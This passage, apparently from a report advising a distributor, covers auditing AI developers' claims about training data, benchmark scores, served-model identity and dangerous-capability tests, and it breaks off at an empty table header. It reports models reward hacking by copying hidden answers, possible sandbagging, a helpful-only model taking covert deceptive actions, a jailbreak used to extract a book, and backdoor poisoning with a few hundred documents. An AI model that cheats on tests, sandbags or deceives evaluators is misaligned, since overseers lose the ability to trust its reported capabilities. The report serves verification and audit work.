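Even this limited disclosure may not last, because xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. It argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from a partial list of sources. In March, a district judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

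Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The fall may partly reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a developer can disclose a good deal and stay in business. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters for the reliability of its reported test scores.

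The last records to check are the licence files, which are usually confidential. For each licence, the firm should check whether the licensor owned the rights it granted, whether the licence allows AI training and commercial use of the resulting model, and whether it expires. Licences attached to free public datasets need particular care. The European Commission warns that these datasets may still contain material under restrictive terms. Longpre and colleagues, who audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them and often listed the wrong one for the rest.

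Without a licence, a developer in the EU can rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining. The exception covers material the developer had lawful access to, unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. To check this, the firm needs the crawler's records, including any opt-out notice on the site on the day of the crawl. A policy of respecting opt-outs isn't enough, because the crawler may not have followed it.

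### What inspection has found, and what it cost

Outsiders have examined training data most closely during lawsuits, because a US court can order a developer to open its records. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours by November 2024 searching training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's engineers then erased search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that the newspapers needed to trace their articles. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, an inspector who works on the developer's machines should have a contractual right to keep a protected copy of the results.

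In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors used this kind of compulsory disclosure to establish how Anthropic had acquired its books. It had bought and scanned millions of printed copies and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, or around $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books.

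The expensive problem in *Bartz* was how Anthropic obtained the files. A pirated book can have the same text as a purchased one, so testing the model could not have revealed the problem, and reading the training text might not have either. An intermediary that wants to find this kind of fault should ask for purchase records, download logs and the internal messages in which staff discussed where to get data. It should ask about everything the developer collected, because Anthropic also kept pirated books that it didn't use for training.

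An insurer that had covered Anthropic for copyright claims could have had to pay up to the policy limit. A reseller that had indemnified its customers for the model's output would probably have paid nothing, because those customers had copied nothing from a pirate library. The greater risk for the Rotterdam firm is that the model reproduces a copyrighted text for a customer, who then publishes it.

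### How many documents to read

If the developer opens its dataset to the firm, or to an outside evaluator acting as the firm's clean team, someone has to decide how many documents to read. Suppose a fraction *p* of the documents come from a source the firm would object to. The chance that *n* random documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*, so reading that many documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

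If a source makes up 1% of the documents, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one document from it. At a minute each, one person could read them in a day. The firm can use the same calculation to check filtering. If it reads 300 random documents from the filtered dataset and finds no personal medical records, it can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 1% of the data. In a dataset of a billion documents, though, that could still leave nearly ten million records.

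A random sample can easily miss rare documents. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 such documents among a billion, the firm would need to sample about 12 million. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about a century of full-time work. An AI model could read them faster, but it might not recognise a planted document. If it missed half of them, the firm would need a sample twice as large for the same chance of finding one.

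The firm should search for known problems, because searching finds them much better than sampling does. A computer can compare every file with a catalogue of a pirate library, or count the pages from a particular newspaper's website. The firm should use random samples to look for problems it hasn't thought of. It should sample each source separately and choose the documents itself, because a developer could pick clean ones.

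All of these checks cover only the data that the developer gives the inspector. If the developer withholds a dataset, the inspector won't find it by checking 300 documents or 12 million.

### Looking for traces in the model

The model itself may hold evidence of training data that the developer did not disclose. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text better if they have trained on it, so the simplest method measures the probability the model assigns to each word and treats unusually high probabilities as a sign that the text was in the training data. This requires access to the model's output probabilities, which the customer interface may not provide.

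Many of the impressive early results came from a flaw in the tests. One widely used benchmark took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as texts the model had seen, and articles about events from 2023 onwards as texts it had not. A method could score well by detecting mentions of recent events. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr sorted the texts in several such benchmarks into seen and unseen without using the model, and did better than the published attacks.

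Fairer tests take the training texts and the unseen texts from the same collection. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on models with public training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried an attack that needs much more computation, training many comparison models with and without the texts in question. It worked better than chance, but under realistic conditions it ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far too weak to support a claim about one document.

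Dataset inference asks about a whole collection, so that many weak signals can add up. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *LLM Dataset Inference*. A publisher that suspects a developer of using its archive would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It gathers a sample from the archive and a second sample of similar texts that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts.
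2. It runs several membership tests on every text in both samples.
3. It uses part of the results to learn which tests are informative.
4. It checks on the remaining texts whether the archive scores higher than the drafts by more than chance would explain.

In experiments on models with known training data, dataset inference correctly distinguished training sets from unseen ones, with no false positives. The method depends heavily on the second sample. If only the published articles were edited, the model may find them more predictable than the drafts because of the editing. Most claimants have no suitable drafts, so in 2025 Zhao and colleagues proposed having an AI model write the comparison texts and correcting for the difference in style. The Rotterdam firm could use dataset inference if a publisher cooperated and the developer supplied output probabilities, but a distributor would have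 little reason to buy such a test on its own account.

Extraction gives clearer evidence, because the tester gets the model to reproduce the text. Cooper and colleagues (2025) used output probabilities to measure how much of various books could be recovered from models with public weights. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost in full, including the first Harry Potter novel. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used the ordinary interfaces of commercial models to give each one the opening of a book and repeatedly ask it to continue. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

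Recitation is strong evidence that a model trained on a text, because a model would almost never produce a long, distinctive passage by luck. The copy it trained on may still have come from a fan site. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that ordinary membership tests are weaker evidence, because nobody can tell how often they would raise a false alarm. Measuring that rate would require a copy of the same model trained without the text, which nobody has.

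They recommend planting random strings instead. A publisher could draw one code at random from 1,000 and put it on its website. A later model that was not trained on that code would have a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the other 999. The Rotterdam firm could use the same method to check a promise not to train on customers' conversations, by typing random codes into the interface and testing the next version of the model for them.

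Failure to find anything is much weaker evidence. Suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that the developer did or did not train on a pirate library, and that a model can recite one in 20 of the books it trained on. If the firm tests one book from the library and the model can't recite it, the probability that the developer trained on the library falls only from 50% to 49%. If the firm tests 50 books and the model recites none, the probability falls to about 7%, assuming the tests are independent. But a single output filter could block all 50, and then the failures would not be evidence about the training data, so the firm should run this test with the filters off.

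### Proving that the list is complete

A developer could instead prove which data produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a method for doing this a "proof of training data". The developer gives a checker the dataset, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The checker then tests whether this data could have produced these checkpoints:

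1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the document. It combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it will process the documents. Changing one document would change the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same training run.
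3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. The checker recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
5. The checker tests a sample of documents from each stretch of training. A model predicts a document especially well just after training on it, so this advantage should appear at the next checkpoint and fade later. If it never appears, the developer may have skipped the data or faked the checkpoint.
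6. The checker measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and repeats the training for any stretch that looks suspicious, along with a few chosen at random. The result should land close to the developer's checkpoint, though hardware differences prevent an exact match.

Step 5 compares the model's average error in predicting the document with its average error on documents held back from training. If the error is 3.2 on the held-back documents and 2.9 on the document being checked, that document's memorisation score is 0.3. The checker looks for a jump in this score at the right checkpoint.

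Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It exposed a developer who joined two training runs to conceal what went into the first, and one who filled a gap with invented checkpoints. It also detected when 5% of the claimed data was left out of a stretch of training. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, and the memorisation test missed it entirely because the checker doesn't know which documents to test. When the researchers added programming code equal to 5% of one stretch, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating that stretch confirmed that something was wrong.

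Excluding step 6, the new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the original training, or €1.3 million worth for a run that cost €100 million. The main experiment divided training into 18 stretches, so repeating just one would have added nearly 6%. A checker that wanted certainty would have to repeat them all. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to supply training data, discusses an earlier version of the method and points out that checking every step reproduces the training.

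The method's worst limitation for an intermediary is that it misses small additions to the training data. Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It could show that a developer's account of its data is broadly true but miss a few hundred poisoned documents or a small collection of pirated books. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't fix the data in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. The checker would also need the weights, the data and suitable hardware, and few developers would give all that to a distributor.

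The Rotterdam firm can't apply the full method to a model that already exists unless the developer set the seed in the required way before training. It can still ask for a part that takes little work, which is for the developer to hash its dataset now and deposit the hashes with a third party, along with the download logs and crawler records. If a publisher sued three years later, an inspector could check whether the dataset the developer produced was the one it had described when the firm signed. The hashes would not reveal a dataset the developer had left out from the start, so the firm would also want a warranty on data rights that covers everything the developer collected.

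## Checking reported evaluation results and the identity of the model

The developer's file tells the Rotterdam firm that the model solves 80% of a large set of bookkeeping tasks, and the firm would like to repeat this figure to its customers. The figure could be a plain mistake. It could also be an accurate score for a different version of the model, or for the right version with far more computing than customers will get. The firm can check it in five steps:

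1. Get the full test record, which means the tasks, the model's answers, the grades and the settings.
2. Confirm which checkpoint the developer tested.
3. Rerun a random sample of the tasks.
4. Compare the result with the claim, allowing for chance.
5. Confirm that customers get the same model with the same settings.

### What the test record should contain

Developers usually publish their results in a model report, also called a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for what such a report should disclose about each test. They wrote the standard for tests of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, but most of it applies to bookkeeping as well. An intermediary would want these items most:

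- the number of tasks and, if the developer used only part of a larger set, how it chose them;
- who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and whether anyone checked the grading;
- the exact version tested, whether it is identical to the one released, and which safeguards were switched on;
- the prompts, tools and other methods the developer used to get the best out of the model;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score;
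- how well human experts did on the same test.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria they counted went unmet in all three reports. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it prompted and equipped the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. For each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

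Some omissions changed what a result seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

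Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and they examined only three reports, from spring 2025. Their impression is that reporting has since become more detailed. A published report is only a starting point for the Rotterdam firm, which can ask in confidence for things that no developer would publish. The most useful of these is a file with every task, answer and grade from all the runs, not only the best one. With that file, the firm can regrade 50 answers itself, without access to the model, to check whether the grading was fair.

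### How a correctly calculated score can mislead

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes several ways a score can differ from what the model can do. The firm accepting liability can check the record for each one.

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the questions or answers in training, or found them online during the test | Too high | When and where the questions appeared, and who has the answers |
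| Tasks are ambiguous, impossible or wrongly graded | Usually too low | Results of any audit of the tasks |
| The model refuses some tasks | Too low as a measure of ability | The number of refusals |
| The model exploits a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) | Too high | Human review of a sample of successes |
| The software around the model is weak, or the computing budget small | Too low | The software, tools and budget used |

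Which errors matter depends on how the firm will use the score. If it advertises the bookkeeping score, customers could bring claims over a score that is too high. If the score is supposed to show that the model can't help with a cyberattack, the firm should worry about one that is too low. Refusals also count differently in the two cases. The bookkeeping score should count them as failures, because the product has failed a customer whose request it refuses.

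FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, shows how difficult it is to rule out leaks and broken tasks. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these questions and has the solutions to all but 50. It agreed only verbally not to train on them. Nothing shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but an intermediary relying on a FrontierMath score would want to see results on the 50 questions whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

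Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all 350 problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% had errors. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. So a buyer may still be able to use a flawed test to judge which of two models is better, even when the percentage scores are wrong.

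Reward hacking can distort a result just as badly. METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.4 could complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes through shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about six hours. In the bookkeeping test, a model that found the answer file in a folder and copied it would get full marks. The firm could check for such shortcuts by reading a few dozen of the successful attempts.

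The software around a model, which evaluators call the harness, gives it tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in the model's context. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own agent software. Testing in Codex makes sense for estimating what a model can do, and for customers who use Codex. But the Rotterdam firm's customers may connect the model to a ten-year-old accounting package, so the firm should ask for a score from a harness like its customers', or run that test itself.

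### Which version the developer tested

Two well-known disputes from 2025 involved scores for a model other than the one on sale.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it could get over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing per question. No other model then scored above about 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025. Epoch measured about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.

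Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing, or different questions, since it may have run 180 problems and Epoch ran 290. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives a further reason. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract puzzles, had also tested the December model, and OpenAI confirmed to it that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing available. On those puzzles, the December model scored 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one, while the released model scored 41% on "low" and 53% on "medium".

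The gap in the o3 scores therefore came from a different model and different settings, and perhaps partly from different questions. Nobody has published how much each contributed, and there is no sign of an arithmetical or grading error. Chen's claim may have been true of the system he was describing, but a distributor who copied "over 25%" into a brochure for the April model would have misled its customers.

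LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and it uses the votes to rate each model. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The version people could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

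LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena rated the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models. The only problem was that Meta had entered a different model from the downloadable one; the votes were counted correctly. Meta's announcement contained the words "experimental chat version", which gave careful readers some warning.

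The Rotterdam firm should therefore ask for more than a product name. The developer can compute a hash of the weights it tested and state in writing whether the version on sale has the same hash. If the hashes differ, STREAM asks developers to estimate how the versions differ in capability. The written statement should also cover the system prompt, the amount of reasoning, the tools and the filters, because the same weights can give quite different results with different settings. The firm can't check a hash through the customer interface, so it has to rely on the developer's representation. But if that representation is false, the firm can prove it more easily than if the developer had promised "comparable performance".

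### Rerunning a sample of the tests

For the next step the firm draws tasks at random from the full set, after the developer has handed over its record, so that the developer can't prepare for them. If the true score is 80% and the firm reruns 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points. Any result from 72% to 88% would be consistent with the claim. This is enough to expose a model that really scores 50%, but if the true score is 75%, a rerun of 100 tasks would reveal the shortfall only about a fifth of the time.

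How many tasks the firm needs depends on the errors it will tolerate. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of disputing a claim that is true, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true score is 75%. The number of tasks is then

[(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 420.

The firm would dispute the claim if the model solved 322 or fewer of the 420 tasks (just under 77%). It would need about 750 tasks to have a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall.

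With the developer's task-by-task record, the firm can use fewer tasks, because it can compare the two runs on the same tasks and doesn't have to allow for the chance that it drew harder ones. Suppose 7% of tasks go from right in the developer's run to wrong in the firm's, and 2% go from wrong to right. The net fall is again five points, but the firm would need only about 220 tasks for the same 80% chance of detecting it. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot from one run to the next.

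Reruns of this size needn't be expensive. Epoch AI lets a model use up to a million tokens on each FrontierMath problem. At €20 per million tokens, 420 tasks that all reached that limit would cost €8,400. Tasks that require an expert to grade the answers could cost far more.

If the rerun produces a lower score than the one claimed, the firm has to find out why, starting with its own work. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, 10 of the 290 problems failed at least ten times in a row because of connection faults, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. That alone could have lowered the score by about three points. The firm should report such failures separately, as Epoch AI did.

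After that, the firm can regrade the developer's recorded answers. If regrading doesn't confirm the original grades, the claim contains an error. If it does, the firm can run the same tasks twice, once with the developer's exact settings and once with the settings customers get. If the model reaches 80% only with the developer's settings, the difference in settings explains the lower score customers get, as it partly did for o3. If the model falls short with both settings by more than chance would explain, the firm may have a different model from the one the developer tested, or the developer may have reported only its highest-scoring run. To check the second possibility, the firm needs the records of all the developer's runs.

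### Whether customers get the model that the firm tested

A company that serves a model can change it without telling anyone. It may send some requests to a smaller model when demand is high, or use quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to reduce running costs. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models' answers usually included their family name and maker but were unreliable about size or precision. An instruction from the operator could often make a model answer that it was another company's.

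Statistical tests compare answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out an early method:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from a reference, meaning a copy of the model that the tester trusts.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the service under test, with the same settings.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
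4. Add the average count for two reference answers to the average for two service answers, and subtract twice the average for one of each.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation, to see how often chance alone gives a distance this large.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and one answer from each at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

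In simulations with models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study. All of Together AI's services passed, as did those of three competitors.

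Substitution is harder to detect than these results suggest. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original, and when 20% came from the quantized model, the test did no better than chance. They also point out that a dishonest company could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which they often don't document. Allowing for these differences makes a test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted two older tests to allow for them: Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks a service's answer among many answers from the real model. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, neither adapted test detected any substitution.

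The new method in *API-TAIL* runs the claimed model locally and measures how improbable each answer is under that model. Unusual settings tend to make all the answers more improbable, so the method corrects for a shift in the whole batch and then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 experiments, and it raised a false alarm in no more than 7% of audits of any ordinary honest service. In one of the other three experiments, it never raised the alarm when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The Rotterdam firm would be looking for a rather similar substitution.

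This method needs the model's weights, so the firm can't use it on a closed model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a test that needs only text. They ask a service many times for random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers are biased in a different way. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, and the two models were different enough for the test to work, it detected the substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. If they had already profiled the substitute, they could estimate its share of the traffic to within four percentage points.

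An alarm doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues also compared services that offered the same model, and 14 of 15 pairs differed detectably because of quantization or low-level software. A statistical difference may not matter to customers either. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the change in accuracy on programming tasks. After an alarm, the firm should rerun some of the bookkeeping tasks before it accuses anyone.

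Where the Rotterdam firm buys the model also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed an identity check. One advertised GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A distributor that contracts directly with the developer avoids such resellers but still has to watch for changes the developer makes.

Without the weights, the firm needs its own reference, and Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service. While testing the model, the firm can save several hundred answers to a fixed set of prompts, along with the settings and the date. It can send the same prompts again on launch day and every month after that, through an ordinary customer account and mixed in with normal traffic, so that the developer can't easily recognise them. This would show whether the service had changed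 noticeably since testing, and so whether the contract's terms on re-reviewing a changed model should apply. It would not show that the developer had supplied the wrong model from the first day, because the saved answers would have come from that model too.

### What hardware and cryptography can prove

The Google pilot showed that a secure enclave can run a test on a closed model, but not that the model tested was the one on sale. Enclaves could provide that evidence too if the developer also ran its commercial service in them. The chips could then sign a statement of which software and weights they were running, and the firm could compare the hash of the service's weights with the hash from the test. As long as the service kept producing these statements, matching hashes would show that it was running the tested model, provided that the firm trusted the chip maker and somebody had inspected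 the software.

The protection seems to cause only a modest slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited about 16% longer for the first word. With a single request, output per second fell by about 15%. They did not test a large model or one spread over many chips. They think the main obstacle is adoption, because developers have to choose to offer such statements and have to publish enough of their software for the hashes to be informative.

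Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave that output for that input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the developer used the same commitment during the test and in the commercial service, the firm would know that both ran on the same weights.

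Producing the proofs takes a great deal of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which proving one prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. Researchers have since developed faster methods for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial. For now, the Rotterdam firm could more plausibly ask for an enclave.

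Both techniques prove that a certain computation took place, but the computation may have been a poor test. If Epoch AI had run the original FrontierMath in an enclave, the chip would have correctly certified scores on a test in which 42% of the problems contained errors. It would also have certified a score that a model earned by copying from an answer file. Comparing hashes would have shown at once that the version of Llama 4 on LMArena and the version for download had different weights. To find out whether the bookkeeping test measures skill at bookkeeping, the firm would do better to have an accountant read 30 of the tasks.

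## Checking tests for dangerous capabilities

The developer says its model can't break into a well-defended company network or give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. If that is true, the Rotterdam firm has less to fear from weak safeguards, because a criminal who got past them would gain little. But checking that a model can't do something is harder than checking that it can. One successful break-in proves that the model could do it under the test conditions. A hundred failures may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it refused, ran out of computing budget, had poor tools, or deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging.

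Chance can also hide a capability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions a hacking exercise that an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, had failed in all 16 attempts. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts, one succeeded. If the true success rate is one in 30, all 16 attempts will fail 58% of the time, but someone who makes 100 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With 95% confidence, 16 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 17%. So if the developer reports no successes, the firm should ask how many attempts it made.

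### What to ask the developer for

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. To do this, the firm or an evaluator it hires needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the model's written reasoning, adequate tools and computing budget, and the developer's own results.

A tester without access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests (often called "helpful-only") may mistake a refusal for an inability. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who can also switch the filters on and off can estimate how much protection they provide. But the helpful-only version is a poor guide to how the product behaves. Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that the helpful-only GPT-5 took covert or deceptive actions in 28% of test runs, compared with 2.5% for the standard version. A developer is also more likely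 to give the helpful-only version to an outside evaluator than to the firm accepting liability.

The model's written reasoning helps a tester see why an attempt failed. It may show that the model misunderstood the task, decided not to help, or considered giving a wrong answer on purpose. It can also show that the model got a right answer by cheating.

The tools a model is given during a test can change the result substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person that long. When METR ran the model with OpenAI's Codex software instead of its own, the estimate fell below one hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. A tester who had tried only Codex would have badly underestimated the model.

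The amount of computing a test needs depends on the task. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In a hacking test a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73 million tokens, so METR's limit would have stopped at least half of those runs before they finished. The firm should ask for the success rate at several token limits. If the rate is still rising at the highest limit, the test hasn't shown the most the model can do.

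The developer's own results matter because its staff have usually worked with the model for longer than any outsider. If they got the model to complete a task that it failed in the outside evaluator's test, that failure is little evidence that the model lacks the capability. As with the bookkeeping score, the firm should ask for the full record, which can show whether a failure came from the model or from poor testing.

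The firm should ask for results on every model it will sell, including the small ones. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5's smaller "mini" version did better than the full model. With hints, it solved one scenario that neither the full model nor any earlier OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the mini version tends to work for longer.

### What METR took on trust about GPT-5

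METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much a careful outside test can depend on the developer's statements. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its capabilities, or acquire resources and keep itself running outside human control. METR expected this to hold after some further development.

Part of the evidence came from testing. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, which fitted the trend from earlier models, and identified at least seven tasks that the model always failed, apparently because it lacked the ability. METR also used another AI model to review the reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But it acknowledged that it hadn't taken rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. METR also relied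 on a checklist of statements from OpenAI to argue that GPT-5 probably hadn't done so. The last column below lists evidence that could support each statement.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training hadn't made the test results misleading | OpenAI hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records; interviews with the staff who trained the model |
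| The model wasn't far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotage | Its capabilities fitted the increase in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor | Computing records; experiments on the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance | Full internal test reports |

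METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But when METR used a longer version of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it had assumed the statements were true without independently verifying them.

The exact wording matters to anyone who might later sue over a false statement. OpenAI could know of a technique that raises scores by a third and still truthfully say that it knows of none that improves them "drastically". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI instead said that it had shared with METR any such techniques it knew of, which leaves open whether any exist. The public can't read the full GPT-5 checklist. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, explained that METR had redacted some details and specific language, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions or tone.

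OpenAI made these statements to METR, so the Rotterdam firm should ask its own developer to make equivalent ones in their contract and to define words such as "drastically". The firm should also check which risks the evaluator examined. METR mainly looked for signs that AI could escape human control. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explicitly left out misuse and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so the firm can learn little from a reassuring conclusion there about whether the model could help criminals.

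### When a model cheats on the test

Some of these access problems had eased by June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report. The measurement still failed, but for a different reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon then depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs:

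| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Problem with this method |
|---|---|---|---|
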